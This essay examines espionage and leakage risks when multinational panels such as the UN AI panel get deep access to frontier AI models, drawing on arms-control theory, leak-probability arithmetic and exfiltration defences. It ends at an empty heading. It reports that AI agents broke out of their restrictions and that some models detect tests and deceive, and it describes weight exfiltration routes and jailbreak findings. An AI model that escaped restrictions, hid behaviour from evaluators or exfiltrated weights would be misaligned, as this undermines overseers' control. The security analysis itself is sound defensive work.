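# Espionage and leakage risks of giving multinational panels access to frontier AI systems

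## What international AI panels do and what deeper access would show them

An international AI panel is a group of experts from many countries, including rival ones, that assesses for governments what AI systems can do and what harm they could cause. Two such panels now publish regularly. Both work from existing research, but much of what they assess concerns frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of these models and keep much of what they know about them secret. A panel that saw more than public material could judge the risks better. That access could also lead to espionage or leakage, because a member might pass a company's secrets to a government, willingly or under pressure, or fail to protect them.

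### The UN panel

The larger project is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Its charter is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August. The panel has 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so none formally speaks for a government. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, both as candidates and throughout their terms.

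More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered the open call in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people. The criteria did not include security vetting; they were expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographic and gender balance, with "due consideration" for government nominees.

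*UN approves science panel on AI impact*, from the Associated Press, names the panel's members from the two leading AI powers. The Americans are Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining and high-performance computing at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing specialist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Russia's only member, Andrei Neznamov, works on AI regulation and ethics. In March 2026 the panel elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

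The panel synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. It must give the General Assembly one summary report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and it can add thematic briefs. It may consult outside experts informally. The resolution gives the panel no power to inspect a developer and no right to unpublished results, and it has no rules for handling secrets that a company chooses to share.

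The panel's terms leave other questions open too. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague text. They did not even decide how the panel would get its rules of procedure. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in 2027, which would be the natural time to add a provision on confidential access if governments wanted one.

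The UN panel as a body has no confidential access, but some of its members presumably see internal company material at work. Oweke counts four of the 40 whose main job is at a large US technology company. Any such access comes from their employer and is subject to that employer's rules.

Much of the panel's work needs no secret information. Its second thematic brief, in November 2026, dealt with how countries can build AI capacity by using existing systems, adapting openly available models or building their own, as reported in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Access to a frontier laboratory would have added little to that brief. The September brief, on AI agents that broke out of their restrictions at the developer OpenAI, came closer to needing such access. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing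 Human Control* relied on what the companies had disclosed, on wider research, and on an investigation by METR, a third-party evaluator (an organisation that tests models and is separate from their developer).

### The International AI Safety Report

The other body is older and has a narrower subject. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair the work. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026. The second report focuses on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

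More than 30 independent researchers write the *International AI Safety Report* and have full discretion over its text. An Expert Advisory Panel of national nominees gives technical feedback on a consolidated draft, as do senior scientific advisers, civil society groups and companies. The nominees differ from the UN panel's members in a way that matters for espionage, because a government or an international organisation chose each of them and a number are serving officials. In the UK government's July 2025 list of the report's advisers, the American nominee is Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel of the US Department of Commerce, and the Chinese nominee is Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

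The United States no longer had a seat by the 2026 edition. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 29 nominating nations, including China but not the United States, plus the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. American companies still took part as reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

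The *International AI Safety Report* synthesizes existing research. Its published process lets nominees read drafts but does not mention confidential models or test data. Half of its secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, but the process does not give nominees the institute's access. The project's working principles include openness of process and transparency, according to the UK government's notice on the report (2024). Sharing the institute's access might be hard to reconcile with those principles, because most readers cannot check a finding that rests on secret evidence.

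### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly had created the UN panel by consensus, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing its 40 members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

The US representative, speaking "with sovereignty in mind", called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, according to the UN meeting record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The representative argued that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition in this century. The Associated Press also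 reported complaints that authoritarian regimes might influence such international bodies and that the selection of members had not been transparent.

The American objection concerned the UN's mandate, not espionage. Neither account of the debate mentions a US warning that members might steal or leak anything, and a panel that reads existing research holds little worth stealing. The remark about authoritarian regimes concerned who would set the rules for AI. The vote is not evidence that Washington had assessed the panel as a security risk.

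Ukraine's objection came closer to the issue of espionage, though it did not allege spying. Its representative expressed serious reservations about the Russian nominee, who, according to the information available to Ukraine, had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine called this a potential conflict of interest, which is a complaint about impartiality. If a panel had confidential access, a member's ties to a state institution would also raise a security concern, because the institution could ask the member for what the panel had seen. The resolution's disclosure rules address bias but were not written to prevent such leaks.

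### Three levels of access

One argument for giving panels deeper access is that outsiders can verify little about frontier AI systems. Developers design most of the methods for testing their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. As a result, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", according to the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel warns against developers' self-assessment but relies heavily on evidence from developers and those close to them for its own claims about capabilities. They want the panel to state how it corrects for this. The panel has few ways to do so using published material alone.

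How much more an assessor could learn depends on the level of access.

**Black-box access** lets an assessor send requests to a model and see only its outputs, as any user does. The assessor can then test whether a particular model gives dangerous answers more readily in some languages than in others. The UN panel reports that models in general produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. To see how bad this flaw is in a new model, an assessor can make the same requests in English and Swahili and count the refusals. The developer's published results, which may all be in English, would not be enough to tell. For a model on general sale, this access costs no more than a subscription. Assessors need the developer's permission when it holds a model back for exceeding an internal risk threshold, as leading developers have begun to do.

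**Grey-box access** lets the assessor see or adjust some of the model's internals, including its activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it works on a request. With it, the assessor can begin to investigate whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Outputs are a poor guide to this because some models can detect tests and some deceive, so a clean set of answers may mean that the model is safe or that it is hiding something. Researchers can instead record the activations while a model produces statements they know to be honest or dishonest, train a small classifier to tell the two apart, and run it while the model takes the test. The classifier's prediction can be wrong, but it provides evidence that the answers cannot. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that, for closed models, independent assessment of such a classifier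 is possible only if trusted evaluators get deeper access.

**White-box access** means seeing everything, including the full weights and the documentation of how the developer trained the model. A model may score well on a safety test because the test and its solutions were in its training data, in which case the score is a poor guide to how the model will handle similar questions. An assessor who can see the model's activations may suspect that it memorised the answers, but needs a record of the training data to confirm this.

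These levels matter mainly for closed models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, panel members and anyone else with suitable hardware can study its activations. They still could not settle the question about training data from the weights alone, because most developers who release weights keep their data and methods private. Access to documents is therefore a separate form of access, and an assessor could read a confidential test report without using the model. "Deep access" covers grey-box access, white-box access, and access to a developer's confidential documents and test results.

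### What could leak

Three kinds of secret are at stake, and a thief would want each for a different reason.

*Model weights* are the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without paying for the training, which only a handful of actors can afford. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. The same would be true of a stolen frontier model. The thief could also use it to help build a successor, since access to frontier models is becoming an important input to developing the next generation.

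*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run a model well, such as data recipes, architecture and training methods. A stolen method can improve every model its holder trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which becomes outdated as newer ones appear. Methods are most valuable to developers short of computing power, because a more efficient method partly makes up for the shortage. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. This gives Chinese developers a clear incentive to acquire such methods. Some of these secrets are short enough for a visitor to memorise.

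*Hazardous capability findings* are test results or methods that show how a model can help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or weapons. A sequence of prompts that defeats a model's safeguards works for anyone with an account until the developer fixes the weakness. If testers found that a model can break into a certain kind of network, their notes partly explain how to do it. Even a score alone has intelligence value, since a rival state can learn from it what a competitor's unreleased model can already do and which lines of work are worth copying.

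A panel does not need these three equally. Its members can advise governments on risk without their own copy of the weights, and they need training methods only when a particular question depends on them. They do need hazardous findings, because those are what the panel exists to assess, and without them it would be in roughly the same position as now. The UN panel expects national security considerations to restrict access to the most powerful models. It remains open whether the risk of leakage rules out deep access for a multinational panel altogether, confines it to national bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, or calls for particular safeguards under which experts from rival states could still see what they need.

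## Theory: when openness to a rival costs more security than it brings

Long before AI, rivals that tried to limit each other's weapons had to decide how much of their own arsenals to reveal. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models that decision as a bargain between two states, and researchers who study how to verify AI agreements now draw on its argument. The argument gives the conditions under which a state can safely give a rival access, though it does not fit a scientific panel exactly, because a panel does not look for cheating.

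### Two requirements for an agreement

An arms race wastes money that both sides could keep if they agreed to stop. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, since a state could reassure its rival by letting the rival's inspectors look wherever they liked. States refuse because inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn the layout of a base, the weak points in its defences and what else the army keeps there, all of which would help the inspectors' side in a war or an arms race.

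In the model, one state could arm in secret, and a second wants to prevent that. The second offers the first better terms on whatever they dispute in exchange for not arming, and the first chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. A deal that relies on this openness must meet two requirements.

The *transparency requirement* is that monitoring catches cheating often enough for cheating not to pay. With the subscripts left out, Coe and Vaynman's condition is:

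δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect a programme that has not yet succeeded. A successful programme reveals itself, so the square brackets contain the total chance that cheating is discovered. S is the surplus from the deal, which the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw if it finds cheating. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, where W is what the state could expect from a conflict once it had the new arms, V is what it would get as punishment, and k is the cost of arming. The factor δ discounts the future. Solving for τ gives the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating.

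The *security requirement* limits how much monitoring a state can safely accept. If monitoring reveals too much, the monitoring state will do better by exploiting what it has learned, through an attack or its own arms build-up, than by keeping to the deal. The other state can foresee this and will refuse to open up that far. An agreement based on openness is therefore possible only if some level of monitoring is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe. States do not need this openness when spies and satellites alone provide enough assurance.

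In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and however little they trusted each other. The obstacle to a deal is the other information that monitoring reveals. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three very different settings: Iraq's dispute with weapons inspectors, the conferences between the world wars, and the Cold War. The documents they cite show officials worrying about the trade-off between openness and security, which is good evidence that it has blocked some agreements. The evidence is weaker for their larger claim that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare, because they chose the cases and each involved other obstacles.

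### An invented example

Suppose two states are considering three levels of monitoring. The numbers are invented. A state that cheats gains 6 units if nobody notices and loses 4 if its rival finds out. The rival values the deal at 5 units, so it will keep to the deal unless it can gain more than 5 by exploiting what its inspectors have seen.

| Level of monitoring | Chance of detecting cheating | Rival's gain from exploiting what it learns |
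|---|---|---|
| Written declarations | 30% | 1 |
| Escorted visits to agreed sites | 70% | 3 |
| Visits anywhere, at any time | 95% | 8 |

With written declarations, a cheat can expect to gain 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3 units, so declarations are safe but do not deter cheating. Visits anywhere would deter cheating, but the rival would learn so much from them that it would break the deal. Escorted visits are safe and also deter cheating. A cheat can expect 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1, and the rival gains 3, which is below its limit of 5.

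Now suppose the agreed sites also house an unrelated secret programme, and an escorted visit reveals enough about it to be worth 6 units to the rival. Escorted visits are no longer safe and the other two levels still fail, so no agreement is possible. The agreement fails only because of what a visit now reveals about the other programme, since the states trust each other as much as before and cheating is no more tempting.

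The states could still make the deal work by redesigning the visits so that inspectors see less of the unrelated programme, as American and Soviet negotiators did for missile factories in the 1980s. Or they could agree on a looser limit, which would make cheating less valuable. If the gain from undetected cheating fell from 6 units to 1.5, a detection rate of about 27% would deter it, and written declarations would be enough.

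### Why AI is a hard case

Coe and Vaynman call secrets "colocated" when they sit next to the thing being inspected, and AI development has many of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists model weights, algorithms, and training and user data among the industry's highly sensitive information. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. A single cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so a monitor who checks how a company used it could also learn which facilities do national-security work and how quickly the country can mobilise computing power.

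How much monitors can learn depends partly on where data centres are built. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would expose fewer unrelated secrets to monitors. It would not protect a company's own methods, which have to be in the data centre.

Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help either. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out that the tools used to detect a forbidden training run can also be used to draw conclusions from data that look harmless. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments. A state that expects this will release less data. Its rival will then be less certain that it is complying and will ask for more access. The state also has to consider what its rival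 could learn by analyzing saved records with future AI systems.

As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that the answer about compliance can be separated from all other information and the inspected side can check what the monitors collected and kept. Daley calls it conjecture whether anyone could do this for frontier computing against a hostile state.

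### How a panel differs from an inspectorate

An inspectorate checks whether a particular state has broken a particular rule, while a scientific panel assesses what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. This difference changes both requirements, sometimes to the panel's disadvantage.

The transparency requirement becomes much easier to meet because a panel has no cheating to deter, so it doesn't need a minimum detection rate to be useful. The written declarations in the example are inadequate for inspection, but a panel could learn something from them, and somewhat more from an escorted visit. The existing panels already publish without any confidential access. A host can therefore offer a panel only a little access.

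A panel makes the security requirement harder to meet, because the host gets less in return. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state accepts some exposure because its rival offers concessions and both avoid an arms race. A panel offers a better shared understanding of the risks, which every government receives whether or not it has opened its laboratories. The exposure would also be uneven, since the developers with the most advanced models have the most to reveal. Daley similarly argues that a state that expects a large lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage has little reason to join a monitoring arrangement, even if the trailing state would welcome one.

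Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party, much like a panel, could get around the trade-off by inspecting a state and telling its rival only whether the state had complied. For this to work, both sides must believe that the third party is impartial and that the rival's spies have not penetrated it. The second is harder to believe of a multinational panel, because some of its members come from the rival state and would see the material themselves, even if the panel could publish only its verdict.

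Filtering also works better for some secrets than for others. A host can often keep model weights and algorithmic secrets from panel members, but hazardous capability findings are what the panel is there to examine. The host can remove the working details of a finding and leave the conclusion, though the panel then has to trust whoever removed them.

In the model, the monitoring state's advantage lasts only while the other state stays open, and ending access restores the earlier balance. That may be roughly right for information about current troop positions. But a rival that has copied an AI system's weights keeps its advantage after the host withdraws access, at least until newer systems make those weights obsolete. A host therefore has more reason for caution before the first disclosure than the model implies.

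However, inspectors in the model work for the rival, while members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity. A rival government learns what they have seen only if a member passes it on or someone steals it from them. The host's loss is therefore possible rather than certain, and its likelihood depends on what the members do together.

### Four risks of working with a rival

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks of joint safety research. Bengio, a co-author, has since become co-chair of the UN panel.

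- **Advancing capabilities globally.** Safety research can make AI systems more capable as a side effect. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A state may not want such improvements to spread, even if everyone gains equally.
- **Advancing the rival's capabilities in particular.** The state that is behind may learn more from the work than the state that is ahead, either from the results or from knowledge and resources that its partner shares along the way.
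- **Exposing other sensitive information.** To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's networks, researchers may need to know how those networks work and where they are weak. That information is sensitive even though it has nothing to do with how anyone builds AI.
- **Creating openings for harm.** A partner might insert a backdoor, a hidden means of entry, into a system that both sides use, or misuse computers that the other side has lent for the project.

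Bucknall and colleagues then consider four kinds of joint work. They judge verification research and writing shared protocols to be less difficult than joint infrastructure or joint evaluation.

Verification, in their sense, means confirming a claim that someone has made, such as how much computing power a training run used. The partners can often limit the work to information they all have. But designing a check that runs on a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and a partner could build in a flaw that it later uses to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Protocols are safer still, because the partners write down practices they already share and nobody needs access to an AI system. The main danger is political, because states and companies have used standard-setting to promote their own interests.

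Evaluation looks for things that the partners do not yet know. It is unlikely to advance AI directly, since testers measure a model and do not improve it, but the other risks are greater. Testers use elicitation techniques to draw out a model's best performance, and these can help anyone who wants a more capable model. The instruction to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved models' results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some of their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives a rival that wants to develop that ability a score to aim for. Testing a model's skill at cyberattacks may require sensitive knowledge about them. In a joint test, the partners may need privileged access to the model and to the systems that run the test, and could compromise either.

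These are reasoned judgements, not measurements. Bucknall and colleagues do not weigh the risks against the benefits of cooperation or conclude that rivals should avoid joint evaluation. The comparison favours verification partly because it covers research on verification methods rather than their use. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors who used those methods inside a data centre could still learn about its hardware and security systems.

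Bucknall and colleagues place the *International AI Safety Report* and the then-proposed UN panel under protocols, as "literature review"-style work. Deep access to models would move a panel's work towards evaluation, which carries larger risks. The added risk would depend on the subject, since Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in joint tests of whether models produce false or biased content. A panel could reasonably have more access for studying how models perform in different languages than for studying cyberattacks.

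### When a state has helped its rival

States sometimes give safety technology to a rival. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security during the Cold War. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on Ding, give the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared basic designs for these with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s.

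This was possible because both countries saw a clear benefit, since an unauthorised Soviet detonation could have started a war that neither wanted, and because the early devices were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons. If the device had been part of the warhead's design, explaining it would have meant revealing that design, and the shared interest in preventing an accident might not have been enough.

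AI safety methods vary in the same way. A developer can describe how it records and reports accidents without revealing how it trains its models. But if it has made a model safer by changing the training, a full explanation may contain algorithmic secrets. The nuclear locks are only a partial guide to panels, because the United States decided what to explain and no one from the Soviet Union inspected the locks. The closest equivalent is a developer briefing a panel on a method it has chosen to share, which gives the panel much less access than letting it pursue its own questions.

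### The arithmetic of leaks

If access creates a chance of a leak, the number of people with access matters. Suppose that each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of leaking in a year, and that one person's leak has no bearing on another's. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With an illustrative *p* of 1%, a group of 40, the size of the UN panel, has about a 33% chance of at least one leak in a year. A group of five has about a 5% chance. Over a three-year term, these chances rise to about 70% and 14%.

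Nobody knows the value of *p* for such a panel. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a closely related formula to estimate how long conspiracies can stay secret, and calculated *p* from three scandals that insiders exposed. The results ranged from about 4 in a million per person per year, for the US surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, to about 250 in a million, for faulty forensic work at the FBI. At the higher rate, 40 people would have only a 1% chance of a leak in a year.

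This is a weak reason to think that 1% per person is too pessimistic. Grimes deliberately overcounted the people who knew each secret, including all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency in the Snowden case, so the estimates are lower limits. The leakers were also whistleblowers who wanted the public to know. A panel member might instead face pressure from a government that wanted the leak to stay hidden, and no one can count leaks that stay hidden. In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, the political scientist Scott Sagan describes betrayal by insiders as ubiquitous, even in security organisations, where most people are loyal.

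The number of people who know a secret can also grow. Members who leave a panel remember what they read, so if 40 new members replaced the original 40, 80 people could leak the same finding. If each had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 55%. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adjusts the formula for groups whose size changes by adding up the risk over time.

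The assumption that people leak independently is doubtful, for several reasons that pull in different directions.

**Shared weaknesses.** If all the members read documents on one computer system, a single break-in exposes everything. Suppose a break-in has a 5% chance each year, on top of the 1% risk from each member. The total annual risk is then about 36% for 40 members and 10% for five. Cutting the panel to five still helps, but the remaining risk is about twice what the simple formula gives, because the chance of a break-in doesn't depend on the number of members.

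**Unequal risks.** Suppose 38 members each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and two others, whose governments can pressure them, each have an 18% chance. The average is still about 1%, and the chance that at least one member leaks is about 35%. Without those two members, it falls to about 4%. Who has access can matter far more than how many people do, though a host may not be able to tell in advance which members are vulnerable.

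In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) responds to Sagan's argument that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security. Bunn agrees that a larger force is more likely to include a traitor, but a larger force can also apply a two-person rule, under which nobody handles anything critical alone. If a leak required both members of a pair to collude, and each had an independent 1% chance of being willing in a given year, the chance of a leak from 20 pairs that year would be about 0.2%. Such a rule could stop a panel member from copying files, but not from remembering a short training method or a test result and repeating it at home.

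### How much a panel adds

The harm from giving a panel access depends on how much it adds to the existing risk that a rival could get the secret another way, such as by hacking the developer or recruiting one of its employees. Even a good estimate of the panel's leak rate is therefore not enough to determine that harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 50% chance of stealing a particular secret by other routes and that a panel would give it an independent 10% chance. The rival's total chance of getting the secret is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55%. The panel adds 5 percentage points, not 10, because half the time the rival would have stolen the secret anyway. In general, if the other routes have a chance *q* of succeeding and the panel has a chance *r*, the panel adds *r*(1 − *q*).

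This calculation also assumes that the panel's chance of leaking doesn't depend on whether the rival's other efforts succeed. But a rival might target the panel only after those efforts had failed, and then try harder. If that raised the panel's chance of leaking to 20% in those cases, the panel would add 10 percentage points. The calculation also has to be done separately for each secret and each rival. A high chance that China will steal a model's weights is only weak evidence that it could obtain a particular test result, or that Russia could obtain either.

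The argument that a rival will steal the secret anyway becomes weaker as developers improve their security. Suppose a leak would do the host 60 units of harm, and the host will accept an expected loss of up to 5 units for a better-informed panel. If other routes to theft have a 50% chance of success, the panel adds 5 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 3 units, which the host can accept. If better security cuts that chance to 10%, the panel adds 9 points, or 5.4 units, and the host should refuse. The total chance of theft has fallen from 55% to 19%, but the panel now accounts for almost half of it.

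## What could leak at each level of access

The chance that a panel leaks a particular secret depends on what its members can see. A member who can only send requests to a model cannot copy its weights, but one who reads confidential test reports may learn something damaging without using the model at all. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated different kinds of access against different kinds of risk in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London.

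### The RUSI study

The RUSI study draws on 39 experts, through separate consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The workshops were for AI engineers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and policy experts, some of them from frontier developers. Google funded the study and, as a developer, has an interest in restricting what outsiders see, but the study does not obviously favour restriction. RUSI's summary recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

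Hurel and colleagues sort the risks into seven categories. Model theft means obtaining a working copy of a model. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one, which is the aim of stealing algorithmic secrets. Model manipulation means altering the model, for instance by adding a backdoor, and jailbreaking means getting round its safeguards without altering it. The other three involve failures of legitimate access: someone exposes material by accident, a thief steals an evaluator's credentials, or access stays open after it should have ended. The study's matrix also has an eighth column for weaponisation, which the study treats as a possible outcome of the other seven.

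A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. A medium rating means that the access helps the attacker but is not the main route, and a low rating means that it contributes only a little. The ratings do not estimate how likely an attack is. These are the ones that bear most on a panel, with a dash where the study gives no rating:

| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Jailbreaking | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
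|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and seeing outputs | Medium | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading a model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing a model's internals | Medium | – | High | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | High |

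The ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall. It also rates high for the risks of manipulation, weaponisation and access that stays open too long. A panel could usually do without it, since its job is to assess models.

Hurel and colleagues judge queries and evaluation results to be the least risky overall, but they do not explain how they combined the ratings. The matrix does not clearly support that order, because access to a model's configuration, such as the standing instructions its developer gives it, has no high rating. The overall order is also a poor guide for a panel, because evaluation results are what a panel most needs to see, and they rate high for accidental exposure.

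The study calls its ratings "indicative rather than conclusive". Some of the threats are hypothetical, developers disclose few incidents, and some of the study's real-world examples don't involve evaluators.

A larger limitation is that the study covers only companies and independent researchers who test closed models under an agreement with the developer. It leaves out government regulators and does not consider experts from rival states. State-sponsored groups appear mainly as outsiders who exploit an evaluator's access. Several of the proposed safeguards are contractual, such as a duty to destroy data afterwards. A developer can sue an evaluation company or stop working with it, but neither threat would do much to deter a panel member whose government wanted the material. The matrix's links between access and attacks should still hold for a panel, because a file of weights is equally easy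 to copy whoever has access to it. However, the matrix cannot show how much more likely a panel member is to attempt an attack.

### Model weights

A thief can copy a model's weights directly only by reading them or by breaking into the machines that hold them. White-box access lets an assessor read the weights, but grey-box access does not have to, because a developer can let the assessor see activations or fine-tune the model through an interface that doesn't expose the weights.

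Queries still carry a medium risk of theft because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities. A panel adds little to this risk for a model on general sale, since any customer can collect its outputs, but it could add more for an unreleased model.

A thief who reaches the weights still has to get a very large file out of the data centre. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or one terabyte in total, and the developer lets only 10 megabytes a day leave the data centre. Getting the whole file out would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. The limit works even if the developer doesn't detect the theft. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

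Such limits can also make a theft easier to notice, because a thief who wants to finish quickly has to exceed them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends them for both reasons and reports that Anthropic uses them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for systems that the most capable states might attack, proposes a physical limit on the bandwidth out of the area that holds the weights. This limit is meant to work even if every other defence fails.

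The daily limit of 10 megabytes would hardly affect a panel that took away only text, since that is more than a million and a half words of English. Activations take up far more room. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). One token then yields 2 megabytes of data, and five tokens use up the day's allowance. Assessors would therefore have to analyse the activations inside the data centre and take out only their results.

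The example leaves out several things that help a thief:

- **Commercial traffic.** A model with millions of users sends out far more than 10 megabytes a day. A limit that low suits an unreleased model or a separate system for assessors. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests tightening the limit on a working service by compressing the text, which shrinks much more than weights do.
- **Compression.** Preliminary work that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes suggests that a thief could probably squeeze weights to about one bit each and repair some of the damage by retraining. The file would then take 34 years to leave. With a looser limit of a gigabyte a day, it would take 125 days.
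- **Physical media.** A terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The draft standard itself sends transfers above the limit out on encrypted physical media, so guards have to protect that route as well.
- **Stolen credentials.** A thief who logs in as an administrator may be able to raise a limit that software enforces, or find a copy of the weights that sits outside it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that some developers' researchers still keep weights on their own machines, including laptops.

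None of these gaps is unique to panels, and a host can close most of them during a visit by keeping members away from the machines that hold the weights.

### Algorithmic secrets

A limit on bandwidth does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. A training recipe of 10 kilobytes, or about 1,700 words, uses a thousandth of one day's allowance in the example. The code for a whole training system would use a fifth of the allowance, or 2 megabytes, if it ran to 50,000 lines of 40 bytes each. A specialist could also get the recipe past any monitor by memorising it, though nobody could memorise that much code.

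*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND that consulted 20 experts, lists 44 routes by which algorithmic secrets can leak. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to algorithmic secrets, including drawing people out in conversation, reading over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees. Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence, which means recruiting or manipulating people, as the most serious threat. They also pointed out that some of the most important ideas in AI are compact enough to leak in casual talk at a party.

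In RUSI's matrix, access to training data carries the highest risk that someone could reconstruct a model's capabilities, because the data come with the developer's methods and alignment techniques. The model's internals are a medium risk because they reveal its architecture. Evaluation results are also a medium risk because they show what a developer is working towards. Queries reveal the least, though an outsider can sometimes infer a method from how a product behaves.

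A developer would seldom notice the theft, because the panel member is there to read the document and nothing is missing afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention one way of tracing a leak, the "canary trap", in which a host plants false information and watches for where it turns up. A host could hardly use this on a scientific panel, because its members might repeat the false details in their assessment.

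The loss is limited because a leaked method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. This is little protection against China, which has developers able to use what they learn. A method also loses its value once others discover it or find something better, which can take anywhere from weeks to years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend dividing a secret so that few people know all of it. A host could do the same with a panel by showing a member only the part of a training method that is relevant to the question at hand. The measures at the highest level of protection are incompatible with a panel. They include security clearance or an equivalent for anyone who sees certain secrets, a ban on remote work and restrictions on travel. The UN panel has members of at least 20 nationalities, who go home after each meeting.

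### Hazardous capability findings

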